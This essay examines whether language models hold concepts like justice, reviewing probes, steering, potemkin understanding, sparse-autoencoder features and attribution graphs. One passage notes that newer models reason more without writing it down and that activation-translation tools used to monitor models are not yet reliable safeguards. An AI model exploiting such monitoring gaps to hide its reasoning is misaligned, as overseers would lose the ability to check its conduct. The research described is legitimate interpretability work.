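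A poorly placed threshold could also explain the 51%. Reblitz-Richardson's probes for authority and loyalty, trained on plain sentences, did little better than chance at classifying dilemmas, even though their directions ranked the moral text above its neutral partner in more than 90% of pairs. The different question templates that Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan used for justice and everyday morality could also have contributed.

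Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan later ran checks that cast doubt on their own probes. When they rephrased scenarios without changing the meaning, the probes' predictions often changed. Steering the models along the probes' directions made them more likely to choose A or B but didn't improve their ethical accuracy. The probes may therefore have detected which letter the model was about to give, and some patterns of wording in ETHICS. This is the most direct search so far for a direction representing justice, but it doesn't establish that the models have one.

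It also doesn't separate impartiality from desert. No study appears to have looked for equality and proportionality separately inside a model, although the questionnaire that Yu and colleagues used would have let them score the two separately. Doing so would show whether a single fairness direction averages two standards that sometimes conflict.

### Principles in court cases

An informal experiment in 2026 looked for legal principles inside language models, using 49 landmark US Supreme Court cases. Claude Opus 4.5 scored how much each ruling depended on each of five principles, including equal protection, which is close to treating like cases alike, and due process, which is close to procedural justice. The experiment then gave open models the facts of each case, a legal question and a list of the principles, and asked how the court should rule. Linear probes on the activations just before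 the answer could partly predict the scores in most of the post-trained models, but failed to in most of the base models.

The tasks were very different, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the finding that base models already separate moral foundations. Yu and colleagues gave the models plain text to read, while the legal experiment required them to answer a question, which base models are much worse at. Many of the cases are also so famous that a model could repeat what the court said about them from its training data instead of working out which principles applied to the facts.

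Steering gave mixed results. In Gemma 2 27B, pushing the activations towards a principle introduced it into the model's opinion in 11 of 25 tests but made it less prominent in 4. Pushing them away from a principle removed it in 5 tests but made it more prominent in 7, which suggests that the directions did not isolate the principles.

### Could the directions track emotional tone?

Cheating makes people angry, so a direction for fairness might partly reflect that a text is upsetting. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this possibility but didn't test it by comparing emotional, non-moral sentences with neutral ones. Sentiment was one of the six non-moral properties, but the figure of 0.013 shows only that those six had little in common with one another, not whether the moral directions resemble sentiment.

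Yu and colleagues checked the tone of their scenes with a program that scores text from −1 to +1, based mainly on how positive or negative its words are. The fairness scenes averaged +0.04 and the scenes that broke a convention averaged +0.01, so emotional vocabulary can't explain the fairness direction. Authority averaged −0.19 and loyalty +0.21, so emotional vocabulary could more plausibly explain those two directions.

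A scene can be upsetting without any upsetting words, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5's *afraid* vector responded to the size of a painkiller dose when only the number changed, and a model might similarly respond to how badly someone has behaved. People probably consider cheating worse than bad manners, so the fairness direction could partly measure how serious a wrong is. Comparing fairness scenes with scenes from other moral foundations that people rate as equally wrong would help separate fairness from seriousness.

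GPT-5 mini may also describe cheating in characteristic phrases, so the directions could reflect its wording instead of cheating itself. In a survey, 39 people rated the new scenes about as wrong as the original ones (3.31 versus 3.45 on a scale from 1 to 5), but these ratings don't measure habits of wording. The Reddit posts are a better safeguard, because people wrote them and they weren't used to compute the directions.

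### From cases to general statements

The fairness directions come from cases in which someone does something to someone else, not from a definition of fairness, so they are mainly relevant to the story side of Benzon's puzzle. But a single sentence about cheating has much less structure than the market story, in which Rodrigo also has to repay the people he cheated.

The steering experiment of Yu and colleagues goes somewhat beyond particular cases, because the questionnaire includes general statements, such as "Hard-working people should end up with more money", that involve no characters or events. A direction computed from scenes of cheating still changed how models rated statements like this. If the effect is specific to fairness, the models must use something in common when they read about a particular cheat and when they respond to a general principle. Researchers could test this by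 checking whether the fairness direction leaves the other foundations' scores unchanged and whether it also makes a model more likely to pick the right definition of fairness.

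## Does a model that defines a concept correctly also apply it correctly?

Steering a model along a direction taken from cases of cheating changes how it rates general statements about fairness. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) studied the step from the general to the particular by asking models to define a concept and then use it. Models that defined a concept correctly often failed to use it correctly.

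In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when it had to complete a poem with a word that rhymed with *out*, it chose *soft*. The researchers then asked whether the two words rhyme, and it correctly said no. They call this *potemkin understanding*, after the Potemkin villages, which were supposedly only painted fronts.

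### Keystones

Teachers can use a few questions to test whether someone understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. A student who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will reveal the mistake.

To make this idea precise, Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a rule that accepts or rejects each text relevant to the concept. One interpretation is correct. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions that a person can answer correctly only with the correct interpretation. Suppose people interpret *haiku* only in the first three ways in this invented table.

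| Interpretation | Accepts a 5-7-5 poem | Accepts a 5-8-5 poem | Accepts a 4-4-4 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | No | No |
| The middle line has eight syllables | No | Yes | No |
| Any three lines will do | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model's interpretation | Yes | No | Yes |

The 5-8-5 poem is a keystone for people because only people who interpret the concept correctly reject it. The model also rejects it, but wrongly accepts the 4-4-4 poem. Mancoridis and colleagues would call the 4-4-4 poem a *potemkin*, a question that a model gets wrong despite answering the keystone correctly. An exam designed for people is therefore guaranteed to work on models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do.

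The argument is sound, but it doesn't show which questions are keystones. The researchers used definitions, assuming that anyone who can clearly define a haiku understands it. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. If so, asking for a definition isn't a keystone question even for people.

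The researchers partly anticipated this objection. They simulated larger keystones, in which a model also had to classify up to four examples correctly, and counted a concept as understood if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. In the conference version by Mancoridis and colleagues, the larger keystones raised the average score from 0.19 to only 0.40. But getting all ten questions right is a demanding standard. If each answer had the same independent chance of being right, a score of 0.40 would mean 91% accuracy per question, and 0.19 would mean 85%.

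The framework also assumes that every concept has a single correct interpretation, which is more plausible for haikus than for justice. A model that defines justice as giving people their due, but judges Alden differently than the test's designers do, hasn't necessarily misunderstood justice. A fair test would need cases that hardly anyone disputes, such as Rodrigo's false scales.

### What the models got wrong

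Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to classify examples, generate an example that met certain conditions, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept.

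The potemkin rate was 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for each of the other tasks. (The conference version gives 0.44 overall for classification, but its figures for the individual models average 0.55.) These numbers are on different scales. Someone who guesses whether an example fits will be wrong half the time, so the researchers doubled the error rate for classification to make guessing equal to 1:

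potemkin rate for classification = 2 × 27.5% = 0.55

The models therefore classified about 27.5% of the examples wrongly. The LessWrong post objects that the doubling makes the results look worse, and halves all three rates to undo it. But the researchers had doubled only the classification rate, so models did fail 40% of the generation and editing tasks.

The averages also hide large differences between subjects. This table gives the percentage of wrong answers, averaged over the seven models, with the doubling removed.

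| Subject | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

Psychological biases were the hardest subject to classify but the easiest to generate examples of. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes when it wrote or edited examples of them, but it misclassified 31% of the posts it was given from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. The correct answer for each post was the one at least two of three psychologists chose. Experts could easily disagree about whether a stranger's post shows a particular bias, so some of the answers counted as errors may be reasonable.

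The game theory results show the opposite pattern, perhaps because the generation tasks required calculation as well as understanding. In one task, a model had to invent a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes, where no player can do better without making another worse off. Someone who understood Pareto optimality could still make a mistake. Each model also had only nine of these generation tasks, and two models failed all of them.

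Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but they didn't test people on the same tasks. The LessWrong post includes a guess that people would do better than the models. Without a measured human error rate, we can't tell how much of the gap is specific to models.

### Do models contradict themselves?

A model that misapplies a concept could have one consistent but mistaken interpretation or several conflicting ones. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate conversation, they asked each model whether its own texts were examples. They doubled the rate of disagreement, as they had for classification, and called the result *incoherence*.

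With the doubling removed, GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, Gemini 2.0 Flash 4.5% and o3-mini 1.5%. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models have conflicting representations of the same concept. That may be true of GPT-4o, but Gemini misclassified 27% of the examples in the main test and seldom contradicted itself about examples it had generated. Its mistakes look more like the result of a consistent interpretation that differs from the researchers' labels. Alternatively, its own examples may just have been easier to classify than those in the main test.

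A contradiction also doesn't show which answer was wrong. If a model fails to write a rhyme and later recognises the failure, the test counts this as incoherence, even though the second answer is correct.

In another test, each model wrote new questions about concepts it had already answered a question on, answered them, and graded its own answers and deliberately flawed versions of them. The grades were wrong about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on potemkins because a model may also overlook its own mistakes. o3-mini did worse here than GPT-4o despite being far more coherent, perhaps because it wrote harder questions.

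All these models date from 2024 and early 2025. Nobody appears to have published results on the benchmark for models from 2026, and its creators don't appear to have published a reply to the criticisms. The rates are therefore poor guides to current models, but the distinction between defining a concept and using it still matters when testing them.

### Software terms

In one study, more recent models seem at first to have the opposite gap, since they notice misused words but can't judge definitions. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each. They removed a phrase from some and replaced words in others with related but wrong ones. For example, an ontology became a "logical structure of the relation" instead of "the terms".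 They then asked models whether each definition was correct.

| Model | Correct definitions accepted | False definitions accepted | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.6% | 37.0% | 37.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8% | 5.6% | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.2% | 3.9% | 29.3 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 32.9% | 10.4% | 22.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 7.9% | 14.3 |
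| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 16.3% | 3.8% | 12.5 |

Most models rejected nearly all the false definitions, but they also rejected most of the correct ones. The last column therefore scores how well each model told correct definitions from false ones. A model that rejected everything would score 0, and one that judged every definition correctly would score 100. Opus 4.6 scored highest, although it rejected the fewest false definitions.

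The models rejected definitions with wrong words more often than those with a missing phrase. Ejaz and colleagues suggest that models recognise when a word is in the wrong context but have only a superficial grasp of how technical terms relate. They concede that a general tendency to reject definitions could also explain the results. Replacing words could also make a definition so clumsy that a model could reject it without knowing the subject. The printed prompt has a slot only for the definition, so it is unclear whether the models also saw the term. If they didn't, many rejections would be understandable.

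This isn't really the opposite of potemkin understanding, because the models only had to judge definitions and never had to apply a term to a case. The study's best evidence about concepts comes from the models' explanations. The standard defines *demand paging* as moving pages of data from auxiliary storage to main storage only when they are needed. Opus 4.6 wrongly accepted a version without the words "to main storage", but its explanation described pages being loaded into main memory. It evidently had the missing information and filled it in without detecting the omission, much as people read past a missing word.

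### Moral principles and moral judgments

In 2024 José Luiz Nunes and others found a similar mismatch in moral judgments. They compared how models, including GPT-4, answered a questionnaire about abstract moral values with how the same models rated short scenes of wrongdoing. A model's answers in one format didn't predict its answers in the other. They called this "moral hypocrisy", and Yu and colleagues describe it as a gap between abstract principles and concrete judgments. The result doesn't show that a model professes values it secretly lacks, as the word "hypocrisy" might suggest.

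Models' moral answers can also vary within a single format. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests for models, describes studies in which moral justifications changed with the political identity mentioned in a prompt. It warns that scores on moral tests don't necessarily reflect stable beliefs.

However, people's judgments of cases don't follow directly from their principles either. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) gave 22 models dilemmas in which they could break a moral rule. In one, the only way to save a gang's hostages is to kill its leader. The researchers then changed the circumstances, for example by making the hostages members of your family. Most changes made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule.

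In a survey on 20 of the dilemmas, 132 people changed their judgments about as much as the models did, but for different reasons. Putting someone close to them at risk raised their willingness to break the rule by 12.2 points, and spelling out the benefits raised it by 8.3. Most models responded most strongly to the benefits. A model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas didn't necessarily change its judgments as they did, so testing models on a fixed set of cases can miss differences in how they apply a rule.

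Someone's judgments can therefore fail to match their principles even if they understand both. The rule against killing, for example, doesn't specify what to do when obeying it would result in other deaths.

### Two patterns, or one that is hard to reach?

A model that defines a concept correctly but misapplies it could have separate patterns for the two tasks, or one pattern that it doesn't use in some tasks. GPT-4o's failed rhyme fits the second explanation fairly well, since the model correctly classified the words as not rhyming when the researchers asked directly.

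The clearest recent evidence for weak access concerns *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others believe and how this affects their behaviour. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested three fairly small models. On one benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B identified characters' mental states 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Adding a reminder of the character's mental state to the prompt raised the accuracy of its behaviour predictions to 63.2%. Since the model could already identify the mental state almost every time, the reminder mostly helped it to apply that information.

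Saxena and colleagues caution that such gains don't prove a model already had all the knowledge it needed. Worked examples raised Llama's accuracy at predicting behaviour to 66.0% but lowered its accuracy at judging that behaviour from 26.2% to 14.0%.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models may use their knowledge of other minds only when a question looks like a theory-of-mind problem. It cites experiments with stories that resemble a classic false-belief test, except that the character's belief is true. Models still tended to treat the belief as false. *BrainBench* (2026) similarly attributes some common-sense failures to knowledge that a model has but doesn't activate. For example, a model may recommend walking to a nearby car wash, although it can state that the car has to be there. This explanation is plausible, but the benchmark can't confirm it because it examines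 only answers.

Reminding a model of a concept's definition doesn't always help it apply the concept. *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026) found that most of the models tested encoded spatial concepts in a way that generalised to new instances, yet answered yes-or-no questions inconsistently. Giving them measurements and an explicit threshold for distance didn't improve their answers. The models may have had trouble connecting a concept to numbers, which recalling its definition wouldn't fix.

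People also sometimes define a concept correctly but misapply it, or apply it correctly but can't define it. Physics students can recite Newton's third law and still think that in a collision a lorry pushes harder on a car than the car pushes on the lorry. We don't usually conclude that such a student has two concepts of force, though perhaps sometimes we should. Most English speakers use *the* correctly but would struggle to define it. Nobody seems to have given people and models the same definition and application tasks, so we don't know whether the gap between defining and applying is larger in people or in models.

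Adding hints or definitions to the prompt could help separate the two explanations. If a model misjudges a story like Rodrigo's but answers correctly when the prompt adds only that the question concerns justice, weak access would be the better explanation, because the hint contains no definition. Success after reading a full definition would be weaker evidence of weak access, because the model could follow the definition without using anything it had already learned about justice.

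Researchers could also examine the activations when the model answers wrongly. If a direction found from definitions still separates just stories from unjust ones, and steering along it corrects the answers, the model has a shared pattern that it doesn't normally use when answering. Separate patterns for defining and judging would be more likely if ablating one set of components damaged only the definitions and ablating another damaged only the judgments. This result wouldn't be very surprising, since the attention heads that represent a relation most consistently across formats can differ from those that most influence the answers.

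Changing the definition would be an even more direct test. Researchers could train a model on texts that define charity as any gift, whatever the giver's reasons, and then ask about the woman who leaves groceries for a neighbour who will decide on her building permit. If the model uses the same pattern to define charity and to recognise it, it should start to call her gift charity. Reciting the new definition while still denying that the gift is charity would suggest separate patterns. But the model might have learned only a sentence, as in the reversal curse, so researchers would need to word the new definition in many ways and check that the model can draw simple conclusions from it.

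## When does an internal pattern count as the model's concept?

If researchers found a direction that separates just stories from unjust ones, they would probably call it the justice direction, but that name could be wrong. In machine learning, people often call any activation a representation, but philosophers of cognitive science usually reserve the word for an internal state that helps to explain what a system gets right and wrong. Harding (2023) adapts this stricter notion to language models in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. In one of her examples, a model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. A researcher might explain that the model took *waltzes* for a verb, but we can't check this without knowing what it would mean for a model to do that.

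Harding suggests that a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria:

- Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
- Use: the model uses this information to perform a task.
- Misrepresentation: the pattern can be wrong about the property in a particular case.

She presents these as building blocks that many theories of representation share, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. The philosopher Nicholas Shea describes a family of such theories, in which a representation is something inside a system that meets two conditions. It has a relation to the world, such as correlation, that the system can exploit, and it takes part in internal processes that serve some task.

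Smoke carries information about fire, to use an example from *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). On the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, a state carries the information that something is true only if it is true. This leaves no room for mistakes, so the first criterion would seem to conflict with the third. Harding avoids the problem by using a statistical notion of information. A pattern carries information about justice if knowing the activations generally reduces our uncertainty about which stories are just, even if it misleads us about some of them.

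### Testing a justice direction

Suppose researchers ask a model whether the victims got what they were owed in each of 100 new stories about cheats, and it answers correctly for 90. They have also found a justice direction using other stories. This table gives invented results for Harding's tests.

| Criterion | Test | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Use a probe to classify the stories | 93 of 100 right | 52 of 100 right |
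| Use | Remove the information about justice and leave the rest | The model's score falls from 90 to 60 | It falls from 90 to 89 |
| Misrepresentation | For the 10 stories the model got wrong, move the activation to the correct side | 7 answers become right | No answers change |

A probe can pass the first test without detecting anything the model has learned. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) describe a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues warn that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. If a probe on a model with random weights also classified 88 of the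 stories correctly, the wording of the stories would explain most of the original probe's 93 correct classifications.

The second test requires more than removing one direction, because later layers might read the information about justice in a way that the researchers' probe misses. Harding therefore requires the intervention to make less certain every successful probe that reads the activations in a way later layers plausibly could. It must also leave the predictions of probes for other properties unchanged. If it also scrambled the information about who paid whom, a lower score wouldn't show that the model had used the information about justice. Harding expects researchers to relax these conditions in practice.

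Existing results meet some of the criteria better than others. The concept vectors that stay stable across formats meet the information criterion well, but they meet the use criterion less well because their effects are weak. Steering towards fairness changes a model's answers to a questionnaire about its values, so later layers respond to that direction. But the questionnaire has no correct answers, so it can't show whether the direction ever misrepresents anything.

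For the third test, suppose the magistrate orders Rodrigo to repay his customers, he pays them in counterfeit coins, and the model answers that they got what they were owed. If the story falls on the just side of the direction, and moving it to the unjust side corrects the answer, then the model misrepresented the story as just. If the story was already on the unjust side, the mistake arose later in the model. Researchers can't use the blacksmith story for this test because people disagree about whether Alden acted justly.

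A direction could pass all three of Harding's tests and still have the wrong name, because the tests depend on labels that the researchers choose. A direction labeled "justice" might instead track whether a judge orders someone to pay, in which case its result for the counterfeit coins was correct. In most stories about cheats, the two properties occur together. To distinguish them, researchers would need stories in which a merchant repays his customers without a judge ordering it, or a rival bribes the magistrate to seize an honest merchant's earnings.

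*Representation in large language models* (2025) criticises Harding's framework because her criteria apply to a pattern only in relation to a particular task, which makes claims about representation less general. It also calls her third criterion unnecessary, because neither representation nor misrepresentation explains a success or failure by itself. Specifying the task does help with Benzon's puzzle, though. A direction might represent justice when a model judges stories but play no part when the model writes definitions. It would then be reasonable to say that the direction represents justice in the first task, and to call it the model's concept of justice only if it also passed the tests in several other tasks.

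### Features and reification

Sparse autoencoders could find a candidate for the concept of justice without anyone first choosing texts about it. In 2024 Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then available to the public. It found features for famous people and places, sarcasm, and errors in code. Many features responded to the same thing in different languages and in images, although the autoencoders were trained only on text. Strengthening or weakening a feature also changed the model's writing in ways that matched the feature's label.

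Anthropic also reported that features often respond both to abstract discussion of a concept and to concrete examples of it. If one feature responded to a definition of justice and to both of Benzon's stories, it would be a natural candidate for the pattern they share. It would still have to pass the other tests, because a list of texts that activate a feature is evidence only about what information the feature carries.

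Benzon expected features to respond in this way, but the research gave him no sense that a model captures relationships between words. He admitted that he wasn't sure what this objection amounted to when features are so abstract. He also worried that the idea of a feature "invites reification", or treating an abstraction as if it were a thing. He had once asked the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who thought that concepts belong to whole populations of neurons, about single neurons that seem to respond to a monkey's paw or to Bill Clinton. Freeman replied that some neurons in such a complex system are bound to respond to odd things, and Benzon felt much the same about features.

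Features for merchants, girls and cheating could be active on both "the merchant cheated the girl" and "the girl cheated the merchant", so a list of them wouldn't show who cheated whom. A feature for the victim of cheating might be active at *girl* in the first sentence and at *merchant* in the second. Its activation would depend on the relation, but it would show only who the victim was, not how the model worked that out. Features can therefore depend on relations among words, but a list of feature names leaves out most of those relations.

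In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, the blogger Robert_AIZI gives a reason to distrust the names researchers give to features. One of Anthropic's best-known features is named after the Golden Gate Bridge. When it is very active, the text is about the bridge, but most of the time it is only weakly active, on text unrelated to the bridge. Robert_AIZI compares the name to calling water "the drowning liquid".

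How much this matters depends on what the weak activations do. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 tokens, with a strength of 5 on the 100 about the bridge and 0.1 on the other 900. Only 10% of the tokens fit the name, but they account for about 85% of the total activation (500 of 590). The name is a fair summary if removing the weak activations hardly changes what the model writes, but otherwise it describes only part of what the feature does.

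### Are features the right units?

Features also depend on how researchers train the autoencoder. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give a typical formula for what training minimises:

loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × number of active features

The autoencoder's training penalty increases by λ for each active feature. Suppose justice adds (1, 0) to an activation and a courtroom adds (0, 1), so a story in which a court does justice is at (1, 1). An autoencoder with one feature for justice and one for courtrooms needs both to represent that story, for a penalty of 2λ. If it has room for a third feature at (1, 1), it can use that one alone, for a penalty of λ. The justice feature is then inactive on stories in which a court does justice.

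Researchers call this *absorption*. In the related problem of *feature splitting*, a larger dictionary, or list of features, replaces a broad feature with several narrow ones, such as punishing cheats and keeping promises. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) cites evidence that no set of basic features stays the same for every size of dictionary. Jørgensen and Hansen cite a 2026 paper by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, who found that even autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. So Benzon's two stories might share a feature in one dictionary and not in another, even though the language model is the same. Features are still useful, but we can't find out how many concepts of justice a model has by counting them.

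A feature's name can also be a poor guide to what happens when the feature is used for steering. Researchers normally check the name by adding the feature's direction at one typical strength and seeing whether the output fits. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tried many strengths. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, they examined a feature labeled as being about disclaimers, such as saying that an AI has no feelings, and comparisons with humans. Without steering, the model included a disclaimer in 97.2% of its answers to questions about what it finds interesting. When they subtracted the direction at about a quarter of a typical activation's length, the figure fell to 61.1%. The share of answers in which the model spoke as "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%, and the text was still fluent.

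Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes a range of the feature's activation, not the whole axis along which its direction changes the output. They had only one clear example, with 36 answers at each strength. A similar feature in a Qwen model gave mostly repetitive text, and a search through the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no other clear examples. They attribute this result to the model's output breaking down at the relevant strengths, so the search doesn't show that such features are rare. A feature's activation is never negative, but subtracting its direction can push a model past the point where the feature is absent, so the "we" answers may be weak evidence of what the feature does in ordinary use.

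They also found that features can have a joint effect. When they suppressed three Qwen features related to philosophy, AI disclaimers and wonder all at once, 7 of 72 outputs contained strings of meaningless codes, sometimes within text that still had the form of a recipe. This happened in only 1 of 90 outputs when they suppressed just one of these features about as strongly, and in none of 360 when they suppressed other sets of three. The numbers are small, but the result supports Benzon's misgiving, because naming the three features separately wouldn't reveal what they do together.

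### Concepts and functions

Some features may stand for operations instead of topics. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, distinguish *value-like* features, which are tied to fixed information such as a city's country, from *pointer-like* features, which support an operation on whatever the prompt supplies, such as copying the word that followed an earlier phrase. A model that understood corrective justice would presumably need value-like features to represent that cheating is wrong, which holds in every story, and pointer-like features to pick out who must repay, which changes from story to story.

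Hoang and colleagues removed each feature from Gemma 2 2B in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. If a feature had one consistent effect, the changes would point in the same direction every time. This was true of only 3 of the 239 pointer-like features they selected, and of 25 of the roughly 10,600 value-like features with enough data. Value-like features were more orderly overall, with 14% to 36% of them, depending on the type of autoencoder, having effects with a simpler structure, usually spread over a few directions.

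The pointer-like features still mattered. On one task, the model had to learn from its prompt which label went with which words. Removing nine of these features lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine random features that were similarly active left it at 93.6% on average. It makes sense for such features to lack a fixed effect, because copying *apple* and copying *car* have to make different words more likely.

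The result counts against the idea that a concept must be one direction with one effect. Features can still count as representations, because Harding's use criterion requires only that the model's answers get worse, and different words may change each time. The result also suggests that a dictionary can contain relational features, which help a model find the right person or word in a particular text. But Hoang and colleagues studied only one small model, and most of the features they examined showed no clear geometry.

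### Features that steer well

The best evidence in favour of features comes from Jørgensen and Hansen. In 2025 the paper introducing AxBench, a benchmark for steering, reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines. Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that poor labels were partly to blame. They matched features to the tags people put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", instead of having a language model describe each feature. They then used the best matches to steer Gemma 2 9B. Another model rated the outputs on how fluent they were, how well they followed the instructions, and whether they included the topic.

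For several forums, steering with the features worked about as well as LoRA, a way to retrain a model using relatively little compute, though asking for the topic in the prompt worked better. Jørgensen and Hansen had filtered out features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, but dropping this filter made only a modest difference. For these features, matching a topic was usually enough to predict an effect on the output. This is good evidence that some features meet the first two of Harding's criteria for the topics they are named after.

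It isn't evidence that features in general are the right units, because the method keeps at most 50 matches per forum from a dictionary of about 131,000 features. The test is also much easier for baseball than it would be for justice. Steering towards baseball only has to make the model mention baseball, while steering towards justice should change whether the magistrate makes Rodrigo repay his customers. A feature that only made the model write about courts could do well on AxBench.

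Training a second network may even be unnecessary. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata's essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes as a working hypothesis that a network's own neurons are its natural units. Cammarata thinks researchers misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises a related Goodfire post, which reports that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's loss by only 2.9%. Nobody outside the leading companies knows whether this also holds for their models, whose designs are secret. If it does, researchers could avoid having to choose a dictionary size. But they could still give neurons misleading names, and Freeman was talking about neurons.

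### From features to sentences

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on breaking models down into understandable components and describing how these interact. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now gives priority to safety work that could bring benefits within 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Translating activations into text has gone better. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, though the team says they aren't reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). These decisions are about what is useful and feasible, so they don't settle whether features are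 real.

One way to translate activations into ordinary language is with a natural language autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained these for three Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Each autoencoder consists of two copies of the model under study. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that nobody can check directly whether a description is accurate, so training rewards descriptions that lead to good reconstructions.

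Sentences can express relations that a list of features leaves out, such as that the merchant cheated the girl and now owes her money, so the method suits Benzon's view of concepts better than features do. It is also a little like metalingual definition, since it explains a pattern with other words. But a fluent description can contain claims that the activation doesn't support. Training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, and the model that writes them may add details that are typical of stories about cheats. Researchers could test a description by swapping the merchant and the girl in it, reconstructing the activation from the edited text, and putting that activation back into the original model. If the model then wrote that the girl repaid the merchant, the activation probably encoded who cheated whom.

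Another tool, the *Jacobian lens*, uses averaged derivatives to estimate which concepts a model represents in its middle layers, and reads them out as single words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably identifies the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. This version also produces a list that doesn't show relations among its items.

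### Graphs of features

Attribution graphs, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, do show connections. Each node is a feature that is active on a particular prompt, and each arrow shows how much one feature contributes directly to a later one. Ordinary sparse autoencoders are poorly suited to this. As Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain, each of their features usually combines a huge number of neurons, and each neuron responds nonlinearly. Dunefsky and colleagues instead use *transcoders*, which imitate a whole feed-forward network using sparse features. This makes the contribution of one feature to another simple to calculate:

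contribution = activation of earlier feature × (vector it writes · vector the later feature reads)

Suppose a feature for cheating has an activation of 2 and writes along (1, 0), and a later feature for unpaid debts reads along (1.5, 1). The cheating feature then contributes 2 × (1 × 1.5 + 0 × 1) = 3 to the input of the unpaid-debts feature.

Researchers could use graphs like this to look for a feature that different cases of justice might share, representing that someone has not received what they are due. If it exists, the features for false scales in one story and for a broken promise in another should both lead to it later in the model's computation. To check that the model uses it, researchers could remove it and see whether the model becomes less likely to predict repayment or compensation in both stories.

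Attribution graphs therefore answer part of Benzon's complaint, but their arrows show causal relations inside the model, not relations between people in a story. An arrow from cheating to an unpaid debt doesn't show who owes whom. Models typically use attention to help work out roles, and attribution graphs usually take the attention pattern as given. A graph might show that information moved from *girl* to *her* without explaining why it came from *girl* and not from *merchant*. Problems with the dictionary also affect the graph, since splitting a feature adds nodes and arrows. This matters less if researchers can merge the split features and get the same overall route.

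A graph could still represent a story's relations through its structure. Shea includes correspondence, along with correlation, among the relations that a system can exploit. The layout of a map represents the layout of a town by correspondence. To test whether graphs represent stories this way, researchers could compare the graphs for "the merchant cheated the girl" and "the girl cheated the merchant". If the graphs capture the relation, swapping the two people should change which one the arrows show as having to repay. Identical graphs would mean that the method failed to capture who cheated whom, though the model might still represent it.

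## Can relations among words alone give a concept its meaning?

Even if a pattern inside a model passed every test for representing justice, a critic could object that the model learned about justice only from text. On a common view, *coconut* means what it does because it refers to coconuts, so a system trained only on how words are used with other words lacks the most important part of their meaning. Language researchers disagree about this. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of them thought that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

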